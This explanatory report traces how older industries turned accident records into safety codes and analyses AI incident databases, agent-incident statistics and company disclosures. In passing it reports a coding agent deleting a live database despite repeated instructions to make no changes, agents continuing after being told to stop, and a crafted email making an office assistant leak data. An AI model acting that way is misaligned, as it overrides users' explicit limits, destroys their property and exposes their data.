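# Failure histories and safety standards for AI systems

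## How did older industries turn accidents into safety codes?

A failure history is a record of how a kind of system has failed, with the causes and consequences of each failure. Steam boilers, airliners and medical devices all have one, and some of their most important safety rules grew out of particular disasters. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a much shorter record. Researchers and volunteers collect AI failures in public databases, and a few governments have begun to require companies to report them. How much such a record improves safety depends on its quality. The older industries give a fair idea of what quality means, partly because their own records often lacked it.

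### Terms

A frayed lamp cord is a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. If the cord sparks and somebody pulls the plug before the curtain catches fire, that is a *near miss*, an event that could readily have become an incident but did not. If the curtain burns, that is an *incident*, an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too, and would call the burned curtain a "harm event". Here "incident" keeps the narrower sense.

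A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system fails, such as a lamp's insulation wearing through where the cord meets the plug. *Exposure* is the amount of use that people compare the number of failures against. Ten lamp fires a year would be alarming in a town with a thousand lamps but hardly noticeable in a country with a hundred million.

A *standard* is a published set of agreed requirements or practices, such as a specification for the thickness of lamp cord. Manufacturers may ignore it unless a law or contract requires it. A *code* is one or more standards written so that inspectors or courts can enforce them, such as the electrical code that a building inspector applies to a new house. A *regulation* is a binding rule that a public authority issues under a law, such as a ban on selling lamps with uninsulated plugs.

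### Steam boilers

The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson recounts the early history of high-pressure steam engines in an essay for the *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (IEEE PSES, 2021). James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), and he opposed much higher pressures as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and steamboats were the first to use them widely. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 boiler explosions on steamboats killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848.

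Engineers responded quickly to boiler explosions by adding safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson gives two reasons. First, nobody yet understood what happened inside a boiler, so the devices were based on guesswork. Second, the designers assumed that operators would be careful, but the actual operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Critics still mostly blamed owners and operators, and rarely the designers.

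The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then spent six years studying the explosions, using apparatus bought with the US government's first grant for technological research. In its reports, the institute refuted several popular theories about why boilers burst, gave guidelines for building them and urged Congress to legislate. The first laws in Britain and the United States only made negligent owners compensate the families of dead passengers, and they did not reduce the explosions. After more disasters, Congress passed a stronger steamboat law in 1852 and created the first federal agency to regulate private business. Steamboat accidents fell, according to Leveson, though the law did not cover locomotive and factory boilers. But in 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,800 people in what Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, calls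 the largest maritime disaster in US history.

For boilers on land, an insurer acted before the legislatures did. Members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, had debated whether explosions were "acts of God", as many people believed. They reasoned that inspections would make boilers safer and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, according to its present owner, Munich Re. In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a contemporary report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). They also recorded the danger by type of defect, classing 25 of the 47 fractures as dangerous but only 10 of the 54 blistered plates. The company thus had a record of hazards found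 before an explosion, including the number of boilers examined. It also kept a list of explosions across the country. Its specifications for building and maintaining boilers, the "Hartford Standards", soon spread through the industry, according to Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB*.

Private inspection was not enough to prevent boiler explosions. Users kept raising the pressure, from a typical 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after the society's founding in 1880.

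On March 10, 1905, the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, was running an old backup boiler while workers serviced the newer one. The old boiler exploded and shot up through three floors and the roof. Beams and machinery trapped survivors, and broken gas lines fed the fires. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* records 58 deaths and 117 injuries. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes C. E. Roberts, a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, who saw no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". His conclusion should be treated with some caution because his company sold inspections.

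Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, whose first document was three pages long. Manufacturers complained of "needless government interference", but ASME helped overcome their objections, and in 1907 the state passed An Act Relating to the Operation and Inspection of Steam Boilers. The board published its rules in 1908, and they grew into a national code, the first ASME boiler code. According to ASME, this 1914 edition was published in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. It appeared nearly a century after the first explosions in the Patent Commissioner's count.

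### Near misses in aviation

A near miss is easier to overlook than a boiler explosion because it leaves no wreckage, and usually only the people who made the mistake know about it.

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying through cloud toward Dulles Airport near Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 miles out, on a route with no clearly defined minimum altitudes. The crew descended to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport, and the Boeing 727 hit a mountainside in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause. But the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traces that decision to unclear procedures,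 which led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had known about the confusion for several years but had not resolved it.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same descent at the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. The crew reported it through United's new anonymous reporting programme. United warned its own pilots, and the FAA also heard of the event, but the warning did not reach the pilots who most needed it, who worked for another airline. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) explains that no accepted channel existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

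The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, and takes confidential, voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. The FAA pays for it and grants immunity to people who report, while NASA sets its policies and receives and analyses the reports. The roles are deliberately split, and Wei and Heim attribute much of the trust in the system to the fact that NASA does not regulate airlines.

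Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. Under a federal rule, the FAA may not use their reports to take action against them, except where the report concerns an accident or a crime. The other protection covers cases in which the FAA learns of a violation by some other route. It may still record the violation, but it will impose no fine or licence suspension if the person meets the four conditions in NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

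- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign of incompetence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA's analysts strip out whatever could identify the reporter, return the slip bearing the name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

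By April 2026, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). ASRS can't correct hazards itself, so it alerts those who can. The results are often modest. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging and moving a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. The reports have sometimes had larger effects; NASA says they contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight.

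The data have limits, even with millions of records. NASA does not verify the reports, as NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* warns its users. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals also depend on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Intake grew from about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but this does not mean that flying became twenty times more dangerous. The drop from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 came when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so it does not show that flying became safer. ACSF (2026), an aviation safety foundation, similarly says that reports from a separate voluntary programme can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed.

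### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation therapy machine that could treat tumours with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, and if the strong beam fired without the filter, the patient received a massive overdose. Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this on the earlier Therac-20, but AECL relied on software for much of this protection on the Therac-25.

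Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "tremendous force of heat" and told the technician, "You burned me," but the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire without spreading its beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. The physicist later estimated the dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment.

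In July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position and modified the mechanism. It wrote to American hospitals telling them to check the position by eye, but did not mention that anyone had been hurt. In early 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL about a patient's striped burns. AECL had known about the Hamilton patient for months, but it replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the burns and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage".

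Two accidents in Tyler, Texas, were the turning point. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, quickly corrected the mistake and started the beam. The console showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested too small a dose. Because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons, she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient a second time. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The machine went back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who was also overdosed. Both patients died of their injuries.

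This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. Fast typing triggered it, because the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a change the operator made in that time. An inexperienced operator would rarely have been fast enough. AECL could reproduce the fault only after Hager explained this.

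The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in May 1986. Its manufacturer, AECL, was still revising its plan of correction when a second Yakima patient received an overdose in January 1987. The following month, AECL announced several changes, including a hardware circuit that would halt the beam after a single unsafe pulse, regardless of what the software was doing. Leveson and Turner describe this as protection against a wide range of faults, including ones nobody had found yet.

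After the Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents, a 1990 law required hospitals to report device incidents; previously, only manufacturers and importers had to. The FDA extended its procedures and guidelines to software. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which had set up a group on computers in radiotherapy in 1979, increased its work and began developing its own standards. Leveson and Turner give most of the credit for fixing the machine to its users, who met, compared notes and pressed the manufacturer. They are less sure about standards, because a company that complies with one may feel it has done enough.

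### Five features of a usable failure history

Taken together, the three cases suggest five things that a failure history needs before anyone can safely build rules on it.

**Failures are reliably captured.** The Therac-25 case shows how poor capture can be. Leveson and Turner cite a US government audit which found that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. Even the number of Therac accidents is unsettled, since Leveson's boiler essay says seven. Aviation does much better. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's database, and at least ten other systems supplement the main one. Such estimates are rare because they require some way of counting unreported events.

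**Exposure is known.** A March 1881 magazine article, now online as Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, used the Hartford company's records to report 170 explosions in the previous year, which killed 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, at 47. They may have run their boilers badly or simply had a great many of them, and we can't tell which without knowing how many boilers were in use. Aviation has come closest to solving this problem. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how airlines, which once used flight recorders only to explain crashes, now analyse their data from every flight. Because that data includes uneventful landings, airlines can calculate how often planes approach a particular runway too fast and badly aligned.

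**Investigators establish the causes.** The NTSB could trace a pilot's decision to a phrase that controllers had been using ambiguously for years. By contrast, Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 accidents never had an official investigation. What the public knows about them comes largely from lawsuits, letters and agency files that two academics pieced together afterwards. Finding causes was even harder for boiler engineers, because the physics of steam generation was poorly understood until well after 1850.

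**The systems are alike enough to compare.** This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed the patients in Tyler, but it hurt no one. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started to practise on it. The staff treated this as a nuisance until after the Tyler deaths, when the school's physicist traced it to the students' odd ways of editing a prescription. Their edits triggered the bug, and the hardware prevented it from causing harm. AECL had reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25 but left out the protective hardware, so the old machine's clean record was weak evidence that the new one was safe. Boilers had a milder form of the problem, as experience gained at 30 psi became outdated at 80 psi.

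**Fixes are checked.** After Hamilton, AECL told hospitals that its modifications had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, though it conceded in its own incident report that it could not be "firm on the exact cause of the accident". The hospital in Yakima believed the number, and its physicist later gave it as a reason why the staff had not suspected an overdose. The older industries were weakest at checking whether their fixes worked. Leveson's best evidence that boiler standards worked is that in 1905, after Britain had begun to enforce them, explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, but these figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country. After fifty years of ASRS reports, NASA concedes in its own newsletter that the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable".

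## What public records of AI failures exist, and what can their counts show?

Most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from journalists, not from confidential reports like those pilots make to NASA about their own mistakes. Researchers, volunteers and one international organisation have gathered press reports, court filings and security notices into searchable incident databases. The databases differ in what they count, and their totals are easy to misread.

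### The main collections

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, using aviation as the model. McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a way for them to learn from past failures. A few people already kept lists of AI failures online, but McGregor complained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) that finding relevant cases meant paging through links. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies, backed the database at first. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

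Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to AIID, and an editor decides whether it belongs. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. Editors look for a specific event in which an AI system played a part in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary bad access controls, the event doesn't qualify, because no AI system caused the leak. Editors also normally exclude poor benchmark results, chatbot errors that nobody relied on, and demonstrations of security flaws that did no damage.

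The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automated. Its expert group on AI incidents started the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system led to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The models classify each event once from a summary and again from the individual articles. If the results differ, the monitor uses the most common label among the articles.

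The AIAAIC in AIAAIC Repository stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, and later became a public-interest collection. Its founder, Charlie Pownall, worked in reputation management and kept one of the lists that existed before AIID. People compile the repository by hand from public sources. It covers algorithms and automation that others might not call AI, and controversies as well as incidents, so some entries may record a public dispute but no clear harm.

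The MIT AI Incident Tracker, from the university's FutureTech research group, takes its incidents from the AIID. A language model rates each record for 13 types of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* points out that the counts overlap because one incident can cause several types of harm, so adding them up overstates the number of incidents.

The Agent Incident Registry is newer and much narrower. It covers only incidents involving *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running commands or sending email, with limited human direction. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and court records. They admitted a candidate only if they could retrieve a source and quote a passage establishing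 the event. They also required a feature specific to agents, such as tool use, and excluded deepfakes and audits of biased output. The search produced 602 candidates, which became 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates. The recorded events became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

Up-to-date sizes for these databases are hard to find. The OECD's methodology page gives its monitor's intake as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The lower figure is probably closer, at least for 2025, when Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the intake at about 330 a month. For *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) downloaded the whole of AIID in July 2026 and counted its records. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged AIID, AIAAIC and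 the OECD monitor in September. After removing duplicates and hazards, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016, including 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC together. AIAAIC must therefore hold well over a thousand that AIID lacks.

| Collection | What one record stands for | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event, or a connected series of events, with alleged harm or near harm | 1,597 incidents (July 2026) |
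| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles about an incident or hazard | At least 6,129 incidents, plus hazards (September 2026) |
| AIAAIC Repository | An incident or controversy | No current total; over 1,000 incidents that AIID lacks |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with added ratings | No separate total |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability involving an agent | 487 records (September 2026) |

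### Turning press reports into incidents

A failure may attract one short article or hundreds, so every database needs a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same failure. In AIID, editors attach each report, as evidence, to a numbered incident. In McGregor's example, incident 3 grouped 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. The reports disagreed about how much the technology or the people were to blame, and AIID kept them all so that readers could compare them. By September 2026, the newest incident on the site was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977, according to AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. That suggests four or five reports per incident on average.

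The databases handle later developments differently. Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a local paper covers it, and a regulator opens an investigation weeks later. AIID's editors would attach the regulator's notice to the original incident. The OECD's software gathers articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. It could therefore count the blocked ambulance twice. Failures that lead to lawsuits and inquiries are the most likely to be counted twice because they keep making news.

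Totals can also hide how much incidents differ in size. The Agent Incident Registry gives a whole campaign of attacks one record, however many people it hit. One of its records concerns 16 people whose machines ran an attacker's code without their consent, and another concerns more than 30,000 downloads. AIID's editors may give a campaign one record and add a separate record for an attack within it that has its own date, victim or consequences. Neither practice is unreasonable, but the resulting number of records doesn't measure how many people AI has harmed.

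### Near misses and allegations

As of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident", as Wei and Heim noted, and much of the disagreement is about near misses. Suppose a caller uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money, but a bank employee stops the transfer. AIID's editors would record this as an incident because they include near harm. Under the OECD's definitions, it is a hazard if nobody was harmed, along with many events that never came close to harming anyone. The Agent Incident Registry would include it only if an AI agent had made the call.

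In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the victim clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues listed this in their registry as a demonstration because they found no evidence that any customer had been harmed. AIID's editors, by contrast, would usually file such a finding as an "issue", their term for a danger that has not yet led to a harmful event.

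For an event to count as near harm, AIID also requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot starts moving dangerously, the event qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule excludes a great many events in which a safeguard simply worked as intended. Its drawback is that it would probably also have excluded the blown fuses on the Therac-20, which were a built-in safeguard.

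Near misses seem to be scarce even in records whose rules allow them. An early classification by the AI Incident Database lists 41 incidents as "harm caused", 15 as "near miss" and 44 as "unclear/unknown". This is probably because newspapers seldom write about things that nearly happened, since it would be odd if AI systems really caused harm more often than they narrowly avoided it.

The databases also rely on other people's word that the harm occurred. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" unless a company has admitted the event or a court or regulator has made a formal finding. A settlement does not establish that an allegation is true. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, but nobody there verifies the articles that its software reads. Kumar and colleagues similarly caution that their quotations prove that a source made a claim, not that every detail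 of it is true. An entry in any of these collections means, roughly, that somebody has publicly described a failure and that an editor or a language model accepted the description.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

In January 2026, Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and gave as evidence a 50 percent rise in reported incidents in a year. The rise is real, but it is hard to say what caused it. The number of incidents in a database is, in effect, a product of four quantities:

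recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures that become public × share of public failures that the database includes

The database supplies only the number of recorded incidents. Suppose that people used AI twice as much as in the year before, that each use was a quarter less likely to go wrong, and that nothing else changed. Recorded incidents would rise by 50 percent (2 × 0.75 = 1.5), even though AI had become safer to use. The same rise could come from steady use of systems that had become more dangerous, or from newspapers assigning more reporters to AI.

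For some kinds of failure, only a small share becomes public. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database (AIID) to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent failures inside private organisations. In the early days, the people compiling the database followed up relevant links from the first three pages of Google results, so failures that journalists missed or that ranked lower in the results had little chance of being included.

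Press attention also changes over time. The OECD, which accurately calls its monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", reports that AI incidents seem to be getting more press coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend is good evidence about safety. The second uses the wrong denominator, because the amount of AI news depends on product launches, share prices and elections as well as on how much people use AI.

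The share of AI failures that a database includes depends on who is available to do the work. The leaderboard in AI Incident Database's *About* lists 902 new incidents under Daniel Atherton, AIID's lead editor, more than half of the total in July 2026. The next named contributor has 93. If Atherton took a year off, the database might well record fewer incidents even if AI systems failed just as often. The rules for admitting incidents also change. AIID describes them as "adaptive", and its editors have added to them as unfamiliar cases arrived.

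Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts AIID's yearly totals, cautions that the figures for earlier years keep changing. In September 2026, for instance, AIID's editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. A local television station had reported his arrest in October 2022. Comparisons between recent and older years are therefore uneven, because editors have had much less time to add incidents from the recent ones.

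The hardest gap to fill is exposure, the amount each system is used. Chincholikar and Chawla's sample of AIID incidents at listed American companies includes 86 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 35 for Microsoft. This could mean that Alphabet's systems fail more often, that more people use them, or that journalists watch them more closely. The Hartford inspectors' count of explosions in sawmills also lacked a measure of exposure, though someone could in principle have counted the boilers. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many conversations, searches or agent tasks to divide the incident counts by. A product can also change a great deal while keeping its name, so even a company's own usage figures would need to be broken down by version.

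A count establishes a minimum. If AIID has dozens of well-documented incidents of some type, then that type of failure has happened at least that often in the real world, which counters a developer's claim that it can't happen. Atherton and McGregor similarly call the database strongest as a map of documented events and weakest as a statistical census.

### How the mix of sources decides the answer

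The Agent Incident Registry shows how badly a percentage can mislead, because Kumar and colleagues recorded how each event came to light. They also recorded whether it involved *realized harm*, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Unlike the Copilot email, this was realized harm.

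Of the 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involve realized harm. This share differs greatly depending on how the records became public, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures cause harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or attempted attack, in the field | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability that a researcher or company disclosed | 199 | 2 (1%) |
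| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The first two rows come to 179 cases of harm in 202 records, or 89 percent. The next two come to 5 in 285, or 2 percent. Hardly any group of records has a share near 38 percent. That number is an average of 89 and 2, weighted by how many records of each sort the registry happens to contain:

(202/487 × 89%) + (285/487 × 2%) ≈ 38%

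If security researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with harm just as rare among them, the registry would have 570 of these records instead of 285, and 10 of them would involve harm instead of 5. Overall, 189 of 772 records, or 24.5 percent, would be cases of harm. That share would be a third lower than the actual one, even though agents would be no safer and no victims would have been spared. If researchers had published nothing, the share would have been 89 percent.

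The 89 percent figure also does not measure the real danger. Attacks that fail and agents that stop in time mostly go unreported, so almost any field event that becomes public will have hurt somebody. Kumar and colleagues say their registry cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

Individual publishers can also affect the figures. For much of their analysis, Kumar and colleagues use the 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, itself took the action. Realized harm occurred in 81 of them, or 24 percent. One website about security research supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involves realized harm. Without that website the share rises to 31 percent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 percent. The usual margin of error for 81 out of 336, from 20 to 29 percent, is much too narrow because it ignores where the records came from.

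### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

The same 336 records seem to show that agents cause more harm when they act more independently. Kumar and colleagues labelled each record by the system's most independent action in the event. Assistants respond to a user's request, and approval-gated systems wait for permission before an important step. Semi-autonomous systems, such as the Replit agent, take several important steps by themselves within a task the user has set, and fully autonomous systems run without a person checking each action. The share of records with realized harm rises from 8 percent for assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous systems.

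Most of that rise disappears when the records are split by how they became public. The table below totals the counts that Kumar and colleagues give for each group.

| Records with realized harm | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Attacks and failures in the field | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
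| Disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, harm is common among events in the field and rare among disclosures and demonstrations. The mix of the two differs between levels. Only 7 of the 83 records about assistants come from the field, compared with 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Researchers have evidently spent a lot of time probing office assistants for weaknesses, and their findings add many records without harm to the assistants' column.

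One way to correct for this is to calculate what each group's share would be if all four had the same balance of sources. Kumar and colleagues did this for the full registry and got 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, in order of increasing autonomy, so the shares no longer climb steeply. They do not put much weight on these numbers either, because even in the full registry the approval-gated group includes only three events from the field.

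The registry doesn't show whether more autonomous systems do more damage, though there are obvious reasons why a system that nobody is checking might. To find out, someone would need to know how many tasks agents carried out at each level of autonomy, including those where nothing went wrong, and compare agents doing similar work.

Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents and so benefits when agent failures look common and serious. They disclose their employment as a conflict of interest that bears on how they collected and labelled the records. Anaconda (2026) announced on August 4, a month before the registry's cut-off date, that it had bought the AI-security firm Enkrypt AI. Sahil Agarwal, one of the registry's authors, is a co-founder and the chief executive of Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda acquires Enkrypt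 AI to expand AI security and governance platform*.

The labelling was also not fully independent. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second reviewer checked all of them but could see what the first had chosen. When the registry closed its records, a correction process independent of the company was planned but not yet in place. To its credit, the paper argues at length against the reading of its data that would be most useful for sales, and it tests the effect of one contestable label. Leaving out the 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent itself acted lowers the share of agent-caused events that involved harm only from 33 to 32 percent.

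### Do company filings fill the gap?

Companies know about failures that journalists never hear of, so their own documents might reveal some that the press has missed. Companies with shares on American stock exchanges must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The reports must include whatever a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and a company can face legal liability for a misleading statement. Chincholikar and Chawla checked how many publicly known AI incidents appear in these reports.

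The researchers tried to match each of the 1,389 AI Incident Database (AIID) incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 to a listed American company. They excluded 398 incidents whose records named no identifiable organisation, 400 whose organisation they could not match with confidence, 243 involving private companies and 41 involving foreign or delisted ones. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for more than three-quarters of them. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months.

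Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3 percent, could be identified in the filings. In three more, the company mentioned a lawsuit or investigation that followed but did not clearly describe the incident. A second person who checked the coding disagreed about all three, so Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven as an upper limit. For 278 incidents, they found only general language about the risks of AI, which matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 cases. They found nothing related for the remaining 22. To check whether their search terms had missed anything, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures.

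The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have cost them money or led to court cases. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that had used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring cost at Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. The sample also contained 57 errors by generative AI and 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, but none of these could be identified in a filing.

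Chincholikar and Chawla stress that this is not evidence that the companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, and in 22 of them the company had only hosted other people's content or had no clear role. The search also left out earnings calls, press releases and company blogs, where some of the incidents may well appear. But an investor or safety researcher who relied on the filings would learn about almost none of the failures that AIID's editors found in the news.

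Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample, though it is not entirely separate because it also draws on AIID. They found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents. They also asked the easier question of whether a company had warned investors about the general type of harm involved. In half of the 1,901 incidents they could check, the company had given no such warning before or after the event. The warnings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information that people rely on. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk.

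Both studies started with incidents the press already knew about and looked for them in company documents. The reverse comparison would be more useful for estimating how much the databases miss, but a company would have to open its internal failure records and let someone check how many had become public.

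## Which AI failures keep happening?

The public databases are poor evidence of how often AI systems fail, but they can show that a failure has happened again. A failure can recur in three ways, which need different responses.

A product may repeat its own failure. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Wang, Xiao and colleagues recount in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) that the false answers disappeared for three days and then came back. This suggests that the fix didn't work.

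Products from different companies may also fail through the same mechanism, for example because each company gives its agent a credential that can delete far more than the task requires. If one company fixes its product, the others still have the problem. Finally, different mechanisms may cause the same harm. People may lose their files because an agent misread a request or because it carried on after they told it to stop, and a fix for one mechanism won't prevent the other.

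### Invented citations in court filings

Language models sometimes produce convincing references to court decisions that don't exist, an error known as hallucination. In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, where two lawyers had relied on such references. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" other lawyers against the mistake, but Willison (2025) called that hope naive.

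Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a worldwide list of these cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The list had 116 cases when Willison wrote about it in May 2025. It had about 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 2,184 on October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

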